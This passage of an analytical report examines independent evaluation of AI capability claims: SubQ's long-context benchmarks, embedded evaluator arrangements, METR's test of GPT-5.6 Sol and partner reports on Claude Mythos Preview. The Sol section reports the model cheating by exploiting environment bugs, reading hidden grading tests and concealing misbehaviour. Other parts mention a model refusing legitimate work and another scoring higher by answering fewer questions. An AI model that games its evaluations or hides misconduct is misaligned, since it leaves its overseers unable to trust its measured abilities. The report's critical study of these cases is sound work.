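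The 56-fold speedup also applies to a single attention layer, as Subquadratic's June announcement acknowledges. A model has many such layers and does other work between them. If attention takes up a share f of a model's running time, making it 56 times faster makes the whole model 1 / (1 − f + f/56) times faster. That is about 8.6 times for f = 90% and about 2 times for f = 50%. A customer who expected responses to arrive 56 times faster would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

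The choice of baseline also helped SubQ, because FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023 and its developers have since released faster versions. Appen didn't time any rival sparse method, and a buyer would need those timings before concluding that Subquadratic had solved a problem others hadn't.

### Finding a fact and reasoning about a text

Appen's tests give fairly good evidence that SubQ could find facts in texts of up to 2 million tokens, though it sometimes missed them. On RULER, SubQ found a single hidden fact every time. When the text contained several labelled facts, its score fell from 96% with two labels to 83% with four and 68% with eight. The June version scored 99.12% on RULER overall. With 13 equally weighted tasks, no task could have scored below about 88%, so if the grading was the same, the model had improved a great deal.

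The MRCR result is harder to interpret. At the launch, Dangel reported scores of 83% for the research version and 65.9% for the version customers could use, and said a third party had verified the lower figure. Six days later, Appen reported 86.2% for Subquadratic's "latest model" on the longest texts in the benchmark. With 100 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point difference from the lower figure. Appen may have tested a different version or graded the answers differently, but its summary doesn't identify the version.

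The evidence at 12 million tokens is much weaker. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani say the model tested was a "nano" variant, while Subquadratic's announcement credited the result to SubQ 1.1 Small. The 98% score represents 49 correct answers out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. The task, finding one fact and repeating it, was also RULER's easiest.

Subquadratic's June announcement gives a good example of a harder task, which is interpreting a contract that defines a term on page 2, qualifies it on page 12 and makes an exception on page 46. A model has to find all three passages and work out how they interact. Nobody had tested SubQ on anything like this at its headline length of 12 million tokens. RULER includes some tasks that require connecting facts, but Appen ran it at 128,000 tokens, about 1% of that length.

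The other scores measure general ability, which Subquadratic might have damaged by replacing the attention mechanism in an existing open-weight model. On GPQA Diamond the June version got 85.4%, against 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it was capable but not at the frontier. On LiveCodeBench it was closer, at 89.7% against 92%, although that score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts works. The Next Web reported that figure without mentioning the four attempts. None of these tests shows whether a model can reason over a long text.

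Will Depue, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, told The Next Web that Subquadratic might have built something useful, but that the public evidence did not justify the claim that it had solved the attention problem. His assessment seems right as of June 2026.

### The December release stopped at 4 million tokens

On December 2, Subquadratic released Savant, a new model with a context window of 4 million tokens, to anyone who wanted an API key. Dotson (2026) asked in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* why the window wasn't 12 million. Alex Whedon, by then the chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to the larger window first. That may be true, but the model may also work less well at 12 million tokens, and customers still can't test that.

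Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on all 13 RULER tasks at 4 million tokens. RULER is a much better test than finding one fact, and outsiders can now repeat it. At the listed price of $0.10 per million input tokens, 50 prompts of 4 million tokens cost $20, and a full RULER run with 100 questions per task would cost about $520. Outsiders should therefore soon find any error or exaggeration at this length.

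The evidence on reasoning also improved, though Subquadratic reported it itself. Savant scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, against 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The documents must fit within 1 million tokens, the most that either rival accepts. Savant scored 68% on LongBench V2, which Subquadratic ran with texts of up to 2 million tokens, but the company listed no rival's score. Savant therefore seems about as good as cheaper mainstream models at reasoning over texts short enough for them to read, but it is still uncertain whether it reasons well over longer texts.

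Subquadratic's home page, *SubQ Savant*, quotes the head of CRED, a business data company, as saying that Savant matched frontier models' accuracy on financial filings at about one-twentieth of the cost. This customer report is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone could have worked out the saving from list prices, because Savant's is one-twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's. Subquadratic's own results are evidence against the accuracy claim, since Savant scored 52.2% on Fin-RATE, a test of financial work, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.8%. CRED's tasks may be easier than Fin-RATE's, but the quotation doesn't describe them.

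Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), an outside test of another product, ranked Snap 1.3 first among models built for making decisions. It also reported that Snap's score on one set of questions rose because the model answered fewer of them, while its accuracy there fell from 9% to 2%. Snap's context window is only 384,000 tokens, so the result isn't evidence about a 12-million-token window.

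### Does payment spoil a test?

Subquadratic's fee probably had little effect on Appen's scoring. The benchmarks are public and mostly have fixed answers, and Appen published the 68% score along with the perfect ones. A false score would also have embarrassed Appen once customers could rerun the tests.

Payment has more influence on which tests an evaluator runs and how it describes them. A client is unlikely to order a test it expects its model to fail. Appen's May summary describes the drop to 68% as "not an SSA-specific limitation" (SSA is SubQ's attention method) without showing another model's scores on those tasks. Its June summary invites readers to join Subquadratic's waiting list, which is sales work that an evaluator should leave to its client.

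An evaluator knows, even if nobody says so, that the developer may not hire it again if it publishes bad results. A developer could also hire several evaluators and publish only the best report, much as Meta could choose among its 27 variants on LMArena.

On the other hand, outside tests need funding, and long texts make them expensive. Subquadratic told The Next Web that one long-text test of Anthropic's top model cost about $2,600. Few outsiders would spend that much to test an unknown start-up's model, and they couldn't test an unreleased one without the developer's permission. Without Appen's testing, readers in May would have had only the company's claim that the computation needed for attention grew in proportion to text length, and they might never have seen the 68% figure.

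The fee therefore seems a smaller problem than the client's control over the tests. An unpaid evaluator who checked only whether a small model could find one fact would have produced equally weak evidence about reasoning. A paid evaluator could produce much stronger evidence under a contract that lets it choose the tests, fixes the fee in advance and requires it to publish every result. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath hurt confidence in the benchmark more because OpenAI also received most of the answers.

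In May, Subquadratic's *We're Partnering with LayerLens to Evaluate SubQ* (2026) promised that LayerLens, another testing company, would run SubQ through the same tests as every other model on its platform and publish SubQ's limitations as well as its strengths. The June announcement cited only Appen.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). They will be able to follow models through training and talk to staff. This could let them settle questions that outside testers of Reflection 70B could not, such as which model is answering.

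Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, says Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion. The $2 billion in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of the two companies' investments. Anthropic describes its share as investment in capacity, and it is unclear how much of that Accenture will receive.

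According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will fund the work directly, but Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Developers could pay into a pooled fund and let somebody else choose the evaluators, who could then report bad results without risking their next contract.

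Pooled funding wouldn't remove Accenture's other interest in Anthropic's success. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code, and it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the same day, says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions allow a fixed fee from the developer, but Accenture's existing business with Anthropic appears to break the first.

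Nonprofit evaluators have ties as well. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong views about AI risk, and that their staff move between one another's boards and the AI companies. These ties give an evaluator different reasons to be biased, perhaps towards finding a model dangerous and therefore capable. This is a reason to use several evaluators with different backers, as the forum's letter also recommends.

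OpenAI's plan is vaguer. Constantin reports that on September 22 the company said it would let outside groups run safety assessments while its models were still in training, and that it was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups. It confirmed no partner and set no terms of access. Constantin contrasts Anthropic's arrangement with Europe's conformity assessments, whose assessors have no commercial stake in what they assess. But even a fully independent evaluation would reveal little about whether a model can do what its developer claims if it examined only the model's safeguards.

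## GPT-5.6 Sol: an outside evaluation that produced no reliable score

METR tested an unreleased OpenAI model three months before OpenAI announced its plan for assessments during training. The nonprofit used its own tests and took no payment, so it avoided the main weaknesses of Appen's work on SubQ. The evaluation still produced no usable score because the model cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

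### What OpenAI gave METR

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in a restricted preview on June 26, 2026. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation the same day, when most readers could not yet try the model. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, noted that the restricted preview raised questions about who gets powerful models first and about the government's involvement.

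OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked some of the usual safeguards. Testing the final checkpoint reduces the risk of a mismatch like the one with o3, and a version with fewer safeguards should avoid refusals like those that spoiled some tests of Claude Fable 5. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that this text can reveal when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which an evaluator might otherwise mistake for a lack of ability.

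METR also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, companies gave METR non-public information about their internal models' capabilities and the pace of progress. The guide made it less likely that a poor harness would produce a low score. OpenAI's answers remain self-reported evidence even when an outside evaluator relies on them.

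### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228.
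2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. Where it has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
3. The model attempts each task several times, now usually six, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
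5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the time horizon, the formula is equivalent to:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success. The parameter β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's March estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% reliability and a little over 1 hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. With a β that low, the chance of success falls slowly, and the model would still complete a 30-hour task more than a third of the time.

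A model may always succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of each task, like a new hire, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

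METR fits one curve to all the tasks at once, so better results on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* points to a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours.

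METR has the least data for the strongest models. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. For example, removing the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. On May 8, seven weeks before the Sol evaluation appeared, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Three ways to count the cheating

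METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In some attempts, Sol obtained information METR had hidden from it, such as details of the tests used to grade its work. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had run on the same simple harness.

Automatic marking makes this possible because a program that marks software, unlike Lean, usually checks only whether the finished code passes certain tests. A model that finds out what the tests are can pass them without completing the task.

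| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ because nobody knows how Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to solve those tasks, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times, with one honest success, one honest failure and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating gives 50%, but from only two attempts.

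If the model cheats on all six attempts at a task, excluding those attempts removes the task altogether. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts also assumes that the remaining ones are representative, which they probably aren't if a model cheats more when honest work is difficult.

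The curve then magnifies these differences. With β fixed at 0.6, the success rate on 30-hour tasks, the longest in METR's set, would correspond to the following horizons:

| Success rate on 30-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 36% | About 11.5 hours |
| 50% | 30 hours |
| 79% | About 270 hours |
| 85% | About 540 hours |
| 95% | About 4,100 hours |

METR fits a new β each time, so these are not its own calculations for Sol, but they show why it distrusts long horizon estimates. Raising the success rate from 79% to 85% doubles the estimate. A horizon of 270 hours is also nine times as long as the longest task METR could have given the model, so the estimate depends entirely on the curve keeping the same shape beyond that length.

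The published intervals leave out the uncertainty about cheating. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts, which shows how much the result depends on the tasks it happened to include. The interval for the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, runs from 5 to 40 hours and excludes the higher estimates of 71 and 270 hours. A reader who saw only the lowest estimate and its interval would think the measurement far more certain than it was.

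Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks its harness prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate.

Which treatment to use depends on the claim. A company that wants work done under the stated rules should count cheating as failure, because it can't use a program that merely passes its tests. A researcher asking what Sol could do if it followed the rules should expect 11.3 hours to be too low. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that estimate put OpenAI's most capable model about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and below Claude Mythos.

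The cheating on METR's tasks is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Transformer reports that OpenAI tested the model on coding tasks drawn from its employees' work, and that in about one in 400, Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This category is different from and narrower than METR's definition of cheating, so the rates aren't comparable, but the result suggests that buyers should test for cheating on their own tasks rather than assume METR's experience will carry over.

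### The conclusion METR still drew

METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR based the first of these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, since Opus 4.6 had led METR's list in March at about 12 hours, and a real jump to 270 hours by June would have been extraordinary. But METR reached this conclusion by judgement after its own measurement had failed. Because that judgement relied partly on OpenAI's scores, it is not fully independent confirmation of them.

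The trend works like the prior odds in the earlier calculation. It is least reliable when a developer has made an unexpected advance, which is when an outside measurement would be most valuable.

The failed test still gives a rough lower limit on Sol's capabilities, which is what a buyer needs to check that the model is good enough. Under METR's usual method, which counts every detected case of cheating against the model, Sol did about as well as the leading model of three months earlier. The tasks could not provide an upper limit, which someone would need to check that Sol is not dangerously capable.

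The problem extended beyond Sol. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. Harder tasks would help measure the longest time horizons, but timing humans on them is expensive, and longer tasks may also give a model more opportunities to cheat.

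### Who could have stopped publication?

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its text. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also defended the practice, because it lets developers share technical details without those details spreading further.

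OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on.

The published summary is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not use this right to remove bad news, since METR reported a record rate of detected cheating and incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. But an informal understanding gives an evaluator little protection if a developer changes its mind.

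In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. These terms go further than the understanding METR described. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gives it grounds to dispute a finding. One excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and requires written approval before the tester publishes anything based on them.

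Another excerpt allows researchers to publish results from the version OpenAI has publicly released, but explicitly not from other versions. An evaluator who had tested something like the o3 preview could therefore publish the released model's lower score, but would need permission to reveal the difference between the two. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR may have signed different terms. The clause would probably have mattered less for Sol, because METR tested its final checkpoint.

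METR's policy is to publish any time horizon it considers reliable once the model is public. It warns that its list is incomplete because its capacity is limited. In May, the list had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A missing METR score is therefore weak evidence that a model did badly.

Developers' cooperation strongly affects which models METR covers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, and METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights outsiders can download. METR accepts no payment from developers, but it accepts model access and tokens, which a dissatisfied developer could withdraw.

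### How much access and time do evaluators get?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning or fewer safeguards | Minimal, such as brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates |
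| AL2 | Grey-box: also token probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as methods and sample sizes | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal activity | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | Step-changes, or releases that depend on the result |

METR's access to Sol was black-box in this scheme, although broader than the label suggests. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluations more accurate. Token probabilities, for instance, let an evaluator estimate performance from fewer samples. But token probabilities would not have shown whether Sol could solve a task honestly after it had found a way to cheat.

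Extra time would probably have helped more, because an evaluator could use it to close the loopholes in its tasks, make the rules more explicit and run the model again. METR says a time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs break and several people have to review suspicious attempts. It did not say how long it had with Sol.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most such evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less, including a single week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists more examples from developers' and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of that research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is useful but not definitive.

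| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European standard, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release. At the other extreme, Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Companies often don't disclose how long a test lasted, so these cases may not be typical.

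A longer test makes a mismatch like the one with o3 more likely because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before release. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the evaluator an early checkpoint to use while fixing its tasks and harness, then the final checkpoint for a shorter repeat of the test.

### What became of OpenAI's September promises

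On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would give independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Constantin contrasts this with the company's announcement ten days later, which said only that evaluators might work in its offices for the most sensitive assessments.

OpenAI also published principles for the work the same day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. A delay is sensible when an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, but it is harder to justify for a disappointing capability score, which the developer could fix only by changing the model or the test.

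On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They assess whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its safeguards and monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Their work may reveal a lot about how OpenAI tests its models, but none of the four is tasked with checking OpenAI's claims about what a new model can do.

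Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the arrangement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

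Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control, subject to redactions. It will disclose which of its access requests OpenAI declined. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

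Critics of the programme agree with Transluce about the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge, and the published terms support his argument.

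Transluce's publication rule is the most serious restriction for claims about unreleased models. Its staff may study an internal model closely and still be unable to tell the public anything they found about it. Only the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work will receive the full report.

Anthropic has given METR more access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems, with almost the same access as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026). In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which NPR says prompted concern among researchers. An evaluator with only API access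 could not have studied that question, because the answer depends on how Anthropic's staff use the models.

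## Claude Mythos Preview: reports from partner companies set against outside tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, eleven weeks before METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared. Readers had far more private evidence about Mythos Preview than about Sol. About 50 organisations ran Mythos Preview on their own software, several published their findings, and a government institute tested it separately.

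### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the model on April 7 and claimed that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

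The claim covers finding unknown flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. An attacker needs to do both, but a company that only wants to repair its own software mostly needs to find the flaws.

Building exploits is easier to measure than finding flaws. A tester can give several models the same list of known flaws and count the working exploits each one builds. But nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so a tester can't count the ones a model misses.

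Anthropic's own evidence was correspondingly stronger on exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated an experiment that Anthropic had run with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic measured this itself and didn't give the exact number of attempts, and an exploit for the JavaScript engine alone doesn't defeat the whole browser. But a difference this large is very unlikely to come from luck or small changes in the set-up. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the improvement a "step-change" and give it as a main reason for restricting access to the model.

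### Project Glasswing

Anthropic provided that restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All were to use the model for defence, finding and repairing flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

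Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That is about five times the price of Opus 4.6, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS. IAPS also notes that nobody outside the programme has a full list of participants.

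Anthropic chose the partners and paid for much of their work, and many would want access to its next model, so they were not neutral testers. Their reports could still be informative because they had their own code and experienced security staff, which most outside evaluators lack. But a partner that found little had no duty to publish anything.

In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and its partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. Outsiders couldn't check the total because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The few partners that described their work gave outsiders more information.

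### Mozilla: 271 bugs and a new harness

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the most detailed account. Its *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier project with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Anthropic's May update describes the difference as a more than tenfold increase.

The increase can't all be due to the model, because Mozilla also changed its method. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company then built its own harness, which assigned each copy of a model to one file and let it write and run test cases to confirm suspected bugs. Mozilla tried the harness on a small scale with Opus 4.6, found many more flaws, expanded it to many machines,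 and later switched to Mythos Preview. It credits its results to both better models and better harnessing.

Mozilla's figures break down all the security bugs it fixed in April by source. Three of the numbers below are approximate because the report gives only a rough split into thirds for 111 of the bugs.

| Source of the fix | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
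| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as automated testing with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before Mythos Preview, and then to 423. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin takes the two increases as evidence that the harness and the new model each made a large difference. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and had been accused of exaggerating the model's importance. His interpretation is reasonable, but the second increase probably overstates the model's contribution, because Mozilla was also searching more of its code by then. Mozilla didn't publish how many runs it gave each model or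 what they cost.

April's total also came from a backlog of old bugs, some of them 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla can fix each bug only once, so a single month of clearing the backlog is weak evidence of how many bugs the model would find in a normal month.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, not that anyone has built an exploit. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes, and an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection. The 271 bugs are therefore evidence about finding flaws, not exploiting them.

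Mozilla also judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and said it had seen no bug that an elite human couldn't have found. This closely matches Anthropic's claim, but it is an expert opinion, not a measured comparison. Mozilla has an interest in showing that Firefox is becoming safer, and it had worked with Anthropic since February. However, its posts don't advertise a scanning service, and it opened twelve of the bug reports unusually early so that outsiders could judge their quality.

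### Palo Alto Networks: a year of testing in three weeks

Klarich (2026), chief product officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* on April 17 that the newest models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in less than three weeks. In penetration testing, security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Klarich didn't say how many hours, systems or discovered flaws a year of testing involves, so readers can't check the comparison. Hundreds of the company's best engineers had also worked on the assessment, which would have sped up the testing with any model.

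A month later, Palo Alto Networks reported in the May update of its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) that it had scanned more than 130 products and found 75 flaws, which it recorded under 26 CVEs. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and one entry can cover several flaws. The company usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month, compared with 26 in May.

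Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 75 flaws with a usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month, a ratio of 7.5 to 15. If the usual figure counts CVEs, the headline compares different units, and fivefold is the better estimate. Either way, the baseline is an ordinary month, while the May figure comes from the first full scan of every product with the new tools.

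None of these numbers is for Mythos Preview alone. Palo Alto Networks used it alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which was on public sale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The company found that different models tended to catch different flaws, but it didn't say how many each one caught.

Klarich also told Axios that about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms and that the company had spent a lot of time building its harness. "These models aren't magic," he said. In internal tests the models built working exploits more than 70% of the time, but the company didn't publish the flaws it used, and easy flaws would raise the rate.

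Palo Alto Networks had the clearest commercial interest of the partners that published. Klarich's April post ended by introducing Frontier AI Defense, a paid service to protect customers from the danger the post described. In August, *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (Rubin, 2026) used the name of Mythos 5, the model's successor, to promote the service. A security company gains if its customers believe AI attackers are about to become much more capable. That is a reason to discount the comparison with a year of testing, though it doesn't make the 75 flaws less real.

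### Cloudflare and AWS

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the most useful partner report for judging the model because the company also tested other leading models with the same harness. Those models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but they typically described a bug well and then stopped without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack and write a working demonstration.

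This supports Anthropic's claim about exploits more than its claim about finding bugs. Cloudflare did not report how many bugs each model found, and it thought a clean comparison would be difficult because Mythos Preview did a different kind of work. Anthropic said in its May update that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team would expect from human testers. Cloudflare's post gives neither that count nor a false-alarm rate, and neither company says how many bugs the older models found.

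Cloudflare's copy of the model lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but it still sometimes refused legitimate work. In one case it declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. The model could therefore probably have found more bugs than it did. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of protection its post recommends.

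AWS published the least. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, reports that AWS called Mythos Preview better than earlier models and said it had helped "identify additional opportunities" to strengthen some of its best-tested code. AWS gave no count of these opportunities and no baseline for comparison. It also sells access to Mythos Preview through its Bedrock service. AWS would probably have given an endorsement this vague whether the model was slightly or much better than its predecessor, so the endorsement is little evidence of how much the model improved.

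### The curl project: one flaw in five reports

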